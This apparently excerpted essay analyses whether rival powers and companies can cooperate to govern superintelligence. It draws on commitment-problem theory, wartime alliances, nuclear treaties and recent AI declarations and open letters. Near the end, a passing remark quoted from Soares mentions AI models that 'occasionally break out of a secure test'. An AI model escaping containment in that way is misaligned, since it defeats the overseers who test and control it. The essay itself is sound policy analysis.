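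People often keep promises because they will deal with each other again, but this doesn't help if cheating can eliminate the other side for good, since the victim can't retaliate. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The country could then get its way in every sphere indefinitely, so nobody could enforce its earlier promises. Others doubt that any country could gain such an advantage, since it would have to make itself nearly immune to nuclear retaliation.

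In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Costly signals, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, normally help, but Patell and Guest identify two reasons they may fail here. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has since become overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait, and break it. The second is the type shift problem. A country's intentions can change because new leaders take over or the old ones come to want more power. Fearon's model leaves this problem out because it assumes that motives never change. The weaker country would need reassurance about what the stronger one will be able to do later, as well as what it will want.

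Patell and Guest still think restraint may be feasible, because rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would want to use one against them. The original example shows how much this could matter. Suppose A offers B a fairly generous place under sole control, worth 0.5 to B if A keeps its word and 0.2 if it doesn't. B should accept if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that A will keep its promise. If B thinks A has only a 30% chance of ever becoming strong enough to break its word, B can accept without trusting A at all. If a race offers only a 50% chance of survival, B needs just 26% confidence in the promise.

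The example also suggests that this kind of uncertainty is dangerous, because B may sign after underestimating how powerful A will become and discover its mistake only after giving up its own project. A coalition that depends on B's doubts about A's strength may break up as soon as A's progress removes those doubts.

More reliable arrangements would change what A can do. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. In European balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A could similarly place part of its computing power in B's and C's territory, or build its system to require approval from all three. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures that make it very difficult or impossible for a country to threaten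 its rivals in this way. Like the prohibition on domination, these measures must be in place before A pulls ahead.

AI might make some promises easier to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests lie detectors that could expose a leader's plan to break a treaty, and AI systems that would refuse to help their own country disempower others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes AI systems that could commit to cooperate only if the other side had made the same commitment. It also warns that two sides could use the same ability to lock in incompatible demands, leaving neither able to back down. An AI system that refuses to help A dominate others would reassure B and C only if they could inspect it and A could not secretly retrain it.

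## Historical alliances and treaties built on one shared danger

Rivals have often fought together against an enemy they feared more than each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, treats these alliances as a model for AI. Its governance team proposed a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The same team compares that plan to a defensive military alliance in *The Coalition* (2025).

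Past alliances and treaties can also show what became of the choices that the members' agreement left open. For each one, we can ask what minimum its members agreed on, who decided everything else, whether the weaker members gained a say, and what happened when the danger changed.

### Seven alliances between rivals

MIRI gives seven examples. The last column shows what later became of each partnership.

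| Alliance | Common enemy | Rivals on the same side | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League, 481–479 BC | Persia | Athens and Sparta | At war with each other about twenty years later |
| Holy League, 1571–1573 | Ottoman Empire | Venice and Spain | Venice made a separate peace in 1573 and gave up Cyprus |
| Crimean War alliance, 1854–1856 | Russia | Britain and France | By 1859 many Britons feared a French invasion |
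| Allies of the First World War, 1914–1918 | Central Powers | Russia and Japan | Russia made a separate peace in March 1918, and Japan sent troops into Siberia that year |
| Allies of the Second World War, 1939–1945 | Axis | The Western powers and the Soviet Union | Cold War within about two years of victory |
| Second United Front, 1936–1946 | Japan | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Real cooperation ended in 1941, and civil war resumed by 1946 |
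| Campaign against ISIS, 2014–2019 | ISIS | The United States and Iran | An American drone killed Iran's best-known general in January 2020 |

MIRI draws two main lessons. The first is that governments facing a grave enough threat will set aside old grievances and spend heavily to defeat it. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual economic output. The second is that allies should plan for the aftermath while the danger lasts, because "Coalitions only last so long as their threat does".

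Alliances against a shared threat seem to last at most as long as the threat, and some end well before it does. Venice, Russia and the two Chinese parties all stopped cooperating with their allies while the enemy was still dangerous. Venice wanted its trade with the Ottomans back, Russia had had a revolution, and the Chinese parties were preparing to fight each other.

### The Allies, 1941–1945

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on little except that they had to defeat Germany and its partners. Churchill had opposed communism for decades, but when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, he told the British, "The Russian danger is therefore our danger," a line MIRI quotes.

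In January 1942, twenty-six governments promised to use their full resources against the Axis powers they were fighting, and not to make a separate peace. The great powers kept this promise, which was specific enough that everyone would have noticed a breach. Their declaration also endorsed the right of all peoples to choose their own government. Stalin could accept this because the text didn't specify who would judge whether a people had chosen freely.

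The Allies settled some postwar questions in detail while they were still fighting. Delegates from forty-four countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 to design the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. MIRI cites this conference as an example of planning ahead. Smaller countries gained votes in the Fund and the right to borrow from it, but votes depended largely on contributions. The United States had more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important changes. The Soviet Union took part in the negotiations and was due to have the third-largest share, but it never joined. The agreement on how to run the world economy therefore lost a partner that had been indispensable to the war.

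Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. They agreed on occupation zones in Germany, on a veto for each permanent member of the future UN Security Council, and on terms for the Soviet Union to enter the war against Japan. They were much vaguer about Poland, which the Red Army had almost entirely occupied. Stalin promised free elections there, but the agreement contained no means of enforcing that promise. Roosevelt's chief of staff, Admiral Leahy, complained that the wording was so elastic that the Russians could stretch it from Yalta to Washington without technically breaking it. Roosevelt replied that it was the best he could do for Poland.

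The power that controlled a territory made the choices that the three leaders hadn't settled. The Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas recalled Stalin saying that whoever occupied a territory would impose his own social system on it. The Western powers behaved similarly in Italy, where they gave the Soviet Union almost no part in running the occupation.

Some weaker allies gained much more influence than others. With British support, France obtained an occupation zone and a permanent seat on the Security Council. Poland had fought Germany since the first day of the war, but it was not represented at Yalta and lost its eastern territories to the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States stopped recognizing its government in exile in July 1945, and Polish communists rigged the elections of 1947. When fifty countries met in San Francisco to complete the UN Charter, the smaller ones won a wider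 role for the General Assembly but couldn't remove the veto.

The wartime alliance broke up quickly after Germany and Japan surrendered, and by June 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the United Nations survived. They had written rules about who could vote on what, whereas Stalin's promise of elections in Poland depended on his goodwill.

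This only partly supports the critics of thin goals. The alliance didn't leave Poland worse off, since without it Poland might have stayed under Nazi rule. A thicker agreement might have done better, because the Western leaders had more leverage in 1942, when Stalin badly needed supplies and a second front, than in 1945. But they needed his army too, and insisting on Polish independence would have risked the one goal they all agreed on, defeating Germany.

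### The Second United Front in China

China's Nationalist government, under Chiang Kai-shek, had been fighting the Communists since 1927. Chiang wanted to defeat them before he dealt with Japan. In December 1936, two of his generals kidnapped him at Xi'an to force him into a truce, and the Nationalists and Communists then agreed to resist Japan together.

The Communists were much the weaker partner, but they got good terms. They put their soldiers under Chiang's command in name, as the Eighth Route Army and the New Fourth Army, and received some government money in return. They also gained seats on a national advisory council and permission to publish newspapers in Nationalist areas. Most importantly, they kept real control of their troops and the regions where they were based. Each party decided whatever the agreement left open in the areas where its own forces were strongest.

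China's Communists and Nationalists both used their truce during the war with Japan to prepare to fight each other again. The Communists expanded behind Japanese lines, where they organized peasants and won support with land and tax reforms. The Nationalists used many of their divisions to blockade Communist areas. Cooperation peaked in 1938, during the defense of Wuhan, and was breaking down by the end of that year. In January 1941, about 80,000 Nationalist troops attacked some 9,000 soldiers of the Communist New Fourth Army in Anhui province. About 7,000 of the Communist soldiers died, were captured or went missing. Each side blamed the other, and serious cooperation ended more than four years before the war with Japan did.

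The pact came close to achieving its minimum aim. Neither party made peace with Japan, although a senior Nationalist, Wang Jingwei, defected and led a collaborationist government. But power within China shifted toward the Communists while the truce lasted. Their New Fourth Army grew from about 10,000 soldiers in 1937 to more than 290,000 a decade later. After Japan surrendered, peace talks between the two parties failed, the Communists acquired captured Japanese weapons in Manchuria, and in 1949 Chiang retreated to Taiwan.

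Chiang faced a version of the commitment problem. The Communists couldn't credibly promise to remain a junior partner once they grew stronger, and they had no better reason to trust him. A halt to superintelligence development would carry a similar risk. Governments could obey every limit on training AI systems while building chip factories and recruiting researchers to win the race when the halt ended.

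Poland and the Chinese Communists were each a weak member of an alliance against a terrible enemy. The Communists' army and territory, which their partner couldn't easily take from them, protected them better than any promise about the postwar order protected Poland. Similarly, a country that kept its chips and engineers during a halt in AI development would have more influence over what came next than one that had handed them over in exchange for assurances.

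### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which seismologists couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet government, which suspected spying, offered no more than three.

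In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom left underground tests out and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. All three agreed at least on the need to stop spreading radioactive fallout, which had reached people all over the world. None of them has tested a weapon in any of these places since, and the amount of radioactive carbon in the air peaked within about two years and then declined.

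The ban held partly because it was easy to monitor. Each side could detect fallout from outside the other's borders, so neither needed inspectors. Cheating would also have gained them little, since both could keep developing weapons underground. Each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China, which were building their own arsenals, refused to sign. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

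The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave weaker members cleaner air but very little say over its terms. Any state could join, but amendments needed the approval of all three founders. A group of non-aligned countries proposed an amendment banning underground tests as well, and a conference met in 1991 to consider it. The United States and Britain opposed the ban.

Success also removed some of the pressure for a fuller agreement, because voters no longer worried about fallout in their children's milk. The founders had said in the preamble that they wanted to end all tests, but negotiators didn't complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the United States has threatened to resume nuclear testing and has accused Russia and China of conducting tests.

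The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is good evidence that rivals who distrust each other can keep a narrow agreement for decades. It banned nuclear tests that outsiders could easily detect, and the underground tests it still allowed didn't enable either superpower to defeat the other. A limit on the largest AI training runs might be similarly easy to monitor, while leaving research on better algorithms unrestricted, as the treaty did with underground testing. But the comparison would fail if a better algorithm could give one country a decisive advantage.

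### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes of members

Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in July 1968. They agreed that nuclear war would become more likely if more countries had nuclear weapons. Almost every state has since joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never did.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament in Article VI.

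Under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, doesn't specify how many weapons to dismantle, and names nobody to decide whether a government is negotiating in good faith. The weaker states therefore accepted specific duties that inspectors could check, while the strongest accepted a vague one that they could interpret for themselves. An amendment also needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state, so the strongest states kept what contract theory calls the residual control rights.

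Governments disagreed about this arrangement at the treaty's first review conference, in 1975. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, the nuclear powers wanted to recruit more members and strengthen inspections, while most non-aligned and neutral countries wanted to examine critically how the treaty was working.

The weaker members did have one strong bargaining chip, because the treaty wasn't permanent. After twenty-five years, a majority would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) recounts that when the parties met that year, many developing countries feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. These countries lacked the votes to prevent it. A United Nations conference record shows that Canada submitted its draft for indefinite extension on behalf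 of 103 states and that eight more then sponsored it, while Indonesia's rival draft had fourteen sponsors. But supporters of indefinite extension worried that forcing the decision through on a vote would weaken the treaty's authority, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks.

This worry gave the minority some leverage. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, and the conference accepted the package without a vote. The nuclear powers committed to completing a comprehensive test ban by 1996, negotiating a treaty on the material for bombs, and making "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Arab states obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction.

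Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent, its weaker members could no longer threaten to let it expire. They had traded their best leverage for promises that mainly others had to keep. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty by the 1996 deadline, but it never took effect. Governments haven't concluded a treaty on bomb material or created a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 a review conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on the zone.

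### Protest and the treaty's present condition

Many non-nuclear states later wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing or using the weapons. Its members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

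No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The ban requires broader agreement and larger changes in conduct than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the countries it would change most have stayed out, so it has worked mainly as a protest. Its supporters hope to stigmatize the weapons over time. In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), South Africa's foreign minister says international tension does not justify delay and notes that his country built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them.

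The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. Its May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on criticizing Iran, while Iran objected both to the sentence and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

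Experts disagree about how much Iran explains the conference's failure to reach consensus. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. But Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks this explanation hides shortcomings in the draft. The changes to the draft support Wan. Chatham House reports that the five nuclear powers forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament talks, or even to pursue discussions urgently. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists other passages that were removed or weakened. One was the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, an entitlement the weaker states had worried about in 1995.

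Changes in the danger help explain how the nuclear powers behaved. When the Cold War ended, the United States and Russia dismantled most of their weapons, and the world total fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The cuts probably owed more to the end of the rivalry than to Article VI. Now that the rivalry has returned, several countries are expanding their arsenals. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that the nuclear powers increasingly treat their duty to disarm as separate from other countries' duty not to acquire the bomb, although the original bargain depended on linking the two.

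Resentment of this inequality may now threaten the shared minimum too. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Iranian hardline party called for withdrawal from the treaty and objected to its division between haves and have-nots. By late November, a senior member of parliament was promising that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership wanted one, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. The party's complaint may be partly a pretext, since the attacks have given Iran more immediate reasons to want a deterrent.

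Even so, the treaty has probably done a great deal of good. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing that number from reaching thirty or forty. American guarantees to protect allies such as Germany and Japan and the cost of building a bomb also deserve some of the credit. North Korea is the only member to announce its withdrawal. Most non-nuclear states evidently think they are safer with an unequal treaty than with none.

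Supporters and critics of thin goals can both cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its limited purpose attracted nearly every government and very likely made the world safer. The treaty also legally recognized five countries' nuclear weapons, and nearly sixty years later those countries still decide when, or whether, to give them up. An AI treaty that let the current leaders in the field keep their most powerful systems and prohibited everyone else from building comparable ones could have similar results.

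### Alliances that never formed

MIRI's list includes only alliances that formed, so it can't show how often rivals facing a common danger fail to unite. Even in ancient Greece, the monument to the victory over Persia named only thirty-one communities. Thebes and many others had sided with Persia or stayed out.

Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to form an alliance against Hitler in the summer of 1939, two years before the wartime partnership began. The talks failed partly because Poland refused to let the Red Army cross its territory, since it doubted the soldiers would leave. Hitler then offered Stalin better terms, and the two made a pact and divided Poland between them. All the parties knew that Germany was dangerous, but that didn't settle who would control the territory afterward.

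The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and abandon its own project while the Americans still had their bombs. It refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. This failure may be the closest precedent for an AI agreement in which one country has a clear lead, and we miss it if we count only the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

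Unlike Persia or Nazi Germany, AI is also not an external enemy. MIRI acknowledges that critics could call the threat unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat. It expects the danger to become clearer with time, and suggests that people could think of a data center full of geniuses as a hostile foreign power. That image will persuade people who already expect such a system to be hostile, but an executive who expects it to obey him will see it as a very powerful ally.

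The nuclear treaties are closer to the situation with AI, because their members also owned the dangerous technology and could profit from it. MIRI finds non-proliferation an incomplete analogy, since its plan is a halt that would prevent superpowers as well as terrorists from building superintelligence. At least while it lasted, the halt would avoid the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not.

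But a war ends when the enemy surrenders, which everyone can see. MIRI wants the halt to end once researchers have solved the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and someone would have to decide when they had. If the United States and China led the coalition, they would probably decide this themselves, unless the other members had secured a vote while the two still needed their help.

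## Public declarations on AI compared by length, breadth and effect

Between May 2023 and July 2026, campaigners and AI company employees published four prominent declarations on the dangers of AI. None is binding, so they are weaker evidence than the nuclear treaties of whether parties keep their promises. But they vary in length and in the extent of their demands, and several people signed more than one. Comparing them helps to show whether a shorter, less demanding text attracts more signatories, and who those signatories are.

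The earliest of the four declarations is the single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes a race to build superintelligence, organized the next two, the *Statement on Superintelligence* and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which unions, faith groups and others helped to write. The latest is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

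| | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Keep humans in charge, limit concentrated power, protect children and families, make companies liable | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI |
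| Items | One sentence of 22 words | One sentence of 30 words, with two conditions | 33 principles under five headings | One request, in a letter of about 160 words |
| Signatories | More than 350 experts and executives at launch | 71,390 signatures, including Nobel laureates and celebrities | 908 people and 313 organizations | More than 1,300 employees |
| Refused or absent | Meta's leaders | Chief executives of the leading US AI companies | Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whom the organizers left out | xAI |
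| Was industry inside? | Yes | Its chief executives stayed out | Not in the drafting, though Microsoft's AI chief signed | Yes, and nobody else |
| What followed | Public debate about extinction, but no pause | No prohibition, and a new superintelligence team at Microsoft | Many more endorsements from organizations | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and support from a congressman |

### Short texts with and without a demand

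The 2023 sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but leaves out what anyone should do about it. More than 350 people had signed when it appeared, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a Democratic congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledges.

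Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

Two months earlier, a longer letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked every AI laboratory to stop training its most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), but PBS reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected a voluntary pause.

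The pause letter was longer and more demanding than the 2023 sentence, so comparing the two can't show which quality put the executives off. The October 2025 statement is a better test because it is only eight words longer than the 2023 sentence but calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Treaty researchers would call it thin but deep. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wrote that he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and that none did. The length can hardly have deterred them, so the ban probably did.

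Many other people were willing to support a ban on superintelligence. Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon all signed the petition for one, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The petition's total of 71,390 signatures isn't comparable with the 2023 figure, because the center had mainly gathered experts and public figures, while the later petition was open to everyone and got 5,000 of its signatures through the campaign group Ekō.

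The October statement also commits its signatories to a little more than it first appears to. It would lift the ban only with both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable and strong public support. A company that had convinced every scientist would still have to wait for the public, whereas the 2023 sentence has no such requirement and leaves that choice to the company.

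### Racing safely or not racing

Tegmark wrote in 2025 that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. One camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will inevitably build superintelligence because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should get there first. The other camp doesn't want anyone to race, because its members expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, or to bring tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

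The camp that would race safely and the camp that would not race both signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, but Tegmark says the 2025 statement separated them. He adds that the first camp tends to favor voluntary commitments and self-regulation, while the second wants binding standards, like the rules that keep a medicine off the market until independent experts approve it.

The 2023 sentence therefore left open whether its signatories should build the technology they were warning about. The companies then decided this for themselves, which supports the critics of thin goals. About two weeks after the October 2025 statement, Microsoft announced a new superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). Suleyman had signed the 2023 sentence as head of another AI company.

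But Tegmark himself belongs to the camp that opposes racing, and he wanted the 2025 statement to make the division public. Some people don't fit his scheme. Scott Alexander, for example, would prefer a global pause but wants careful companies to keep their lead in case nobody can arrange one. Others might refuse to sign a call for a ban because they think governments couldn't enforce it. Tegmark also recalls an employee of a leading company who agreed with the statement but didn't sign it because he feared the effect on his career.

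Tegmark defends the vagueness of his statement, which doesn't define superintelligence as a law would have to. He compares it to laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators worked out who counts as a child and what counts as pornography only after most people had agreed that they needed a ban. The comparison works if people agree on the central cases, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a company could say that its next model is merely a very good tool.

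### A long text that left and right both signed

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which closely resembles the menu that Hendrycks had wanted to avoid. A coalition wrote it over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the organizers' announcement, Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. AFP reported 34 principles, but the published text has 33.

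Seven principles are about keeping humans in charge, and one of them repeats the October ban on superintelligence almost word for word. Six more on power oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, call for broadly shared benefits, and require democratic support for major changes to work and society. The other twenty cover matters as different as friendship, free speech and product liability. Companies would have to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties.

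This is a thick goal, and an unusually varied group endorsed it. Hardin lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Over 40 organizations backed the declaration when it appeared, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and the declaration's website now lists 313.

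Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that every extra demand would drive members away from a coalition. The declaration suggests that extra demands can also attract members. A teachers' union has little professional interest in superintelligence but a strong interest in whether chatbots form emotional attachments with children. However, the short October statement had already united Bannon, Beck, Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The longer declaration seems to have added organizations, which have members, offices and money that a list of famous individuals lacks.

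The coalition achieved this breadth partly by asking only for loose agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so nobody has to accept all 33. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, used the same phrase in a supplementary statement and added eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. The institute also rejected the idea that people must accept AI as inevitable.

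Some principles also leave hard choices open. The declaration recommends sharing the benefits of AI broadly but does not specify whether to do so through taxes, wages or public ownership. Bannon and the Progressive Democrats would probably disagree about the method once either had to draft a bill.

Even so, the declaration addresses the problem that most worries critics of thin goals. One principle says that AI development must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future, which is close to the prohibition on domination that could supplement a catastrophe-only goal. Unions, evangelicals and populists of both parties signed the declaration, which is some evidence that such a clause need not break up a coalition. The evidence would be stronger if the signatories had given something up by agreeing to it, but none of them stood to gain by dominating others with AI.

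The coalition is also largely American. China's government could hardly endorse a text that protects free speech and religious practice from AI and rejects systems serving "authoritarian interests". The one-sentence 2023 statement contained no such provisions, and Chinese professors signed it. A declaration with many commitments can unite Americans who disagree on most other issues and still be useless as the basis for a treaty with China.

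### What the companies would sign

According to Ground News, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said the Pro-Human AI Declaration's organizers excluded industry leaders like Altman and Musk because of worries about corporate power, and invited unions, religious groups and civil society instead.

The exclusion was not complete. The declaration's website lists Suleyman among the first four names, although he still leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence. The declaration would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Suleyman might reply that he means to build only a kind that people can control. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised to stop developing any system that could "run away from us", but that promise lets Microsoft judge the danger for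 itself.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country can easily slow down alone, so the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

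The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the only conspicuous absence Mowshowitz noticed was Musk's company xAI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI also helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said he had talked to the White House about the need to pace AI.

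Mowshowitz thinks the letter succeeded because it mentions "pacing" instead of a pause, prepares for a future decision instead of making one, and leaves out extinction. People could sign it whether they expected to need the tools next month or never. He would have gone further, but he thinks stronger wording would have lost signatures.

Nate Soares replied to the letter clause by clause. He welcomed it as progress and particularly liked its frankness about automated research, but objected that "emerging risks" has two meanings. Readers may think of models that occasionally break out of a secure test, while some signatories mean machines that could displace humanity. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better and that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defended the ambiguity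 as necessary to get a broad list of signatories. This ambiguity makes the letter resemble one of Critch's conflationary alliances.

The signatories' own comments confirm that they want different things. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied 70 of them from the letter's website on the day it appeared:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
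- Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued.
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considered voluntary commitments inadequate and wanted binding regulation at once.
- Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

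These five signatories can all support research into tools for slowing AI, but they would probably disagree about who should control those tools and when to use them. Two others raised concerns about concentrated power that do not appear in the letter. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would give a few control of AI, but signed because he hoped early work would produce a better design. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use by a few.

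### Whether companies need a thin goal

AI companies joined both of the texts that would let them carry on as before, but their chief executives rejected the 2023 pause and the 2025 ban. How much each text would require the companies to change explains this pattern better than length, which doesn't fit because the employees' letter is about five times as long as the October statement.

The comparison doesn't show that companies need a narrow goal, because nobody has offered them a broad one without a ban on superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration included that ban, which would probably have kept most of their leaders away even if the declaration had contained nothing else and the organizers had invited them. When OpenAI endorsed the July letter, it cited its mission to ensure that powerful AI benefits everyone, so it might readily sign a general principle about sharing the benefits.

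AI companies would be less likely to accept rules that enforced a principle on limiting their power than the principle itself. Taxes on AI profits, criminal liability for executives or an outside veto over new models would all take something from them. For parties that already hold power, a goal that goes beyond avoiding catastrophe and is specific enough to matter also requires them to give something up. So as long as signing is voluntary, a coalition that wants the companies as members may have to leave the subject of power out of its declaration or mention it only vaguely.

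Outside the industry, at least in the United States, a coalition does not seem to need a modest demand or a narrow goal. Tens of thousands of people accepted a far-reaching demand, and hundreds of organizations accepted a text that was both far-reaching and broad. The case for agreeing only on avoiding catastrophe therefore rests mainly on the parties that could cause one, companies and rival governments. That case is still strong, because a ban supported by every church and union has no effect if the laboratories keep working and no government intervenes.

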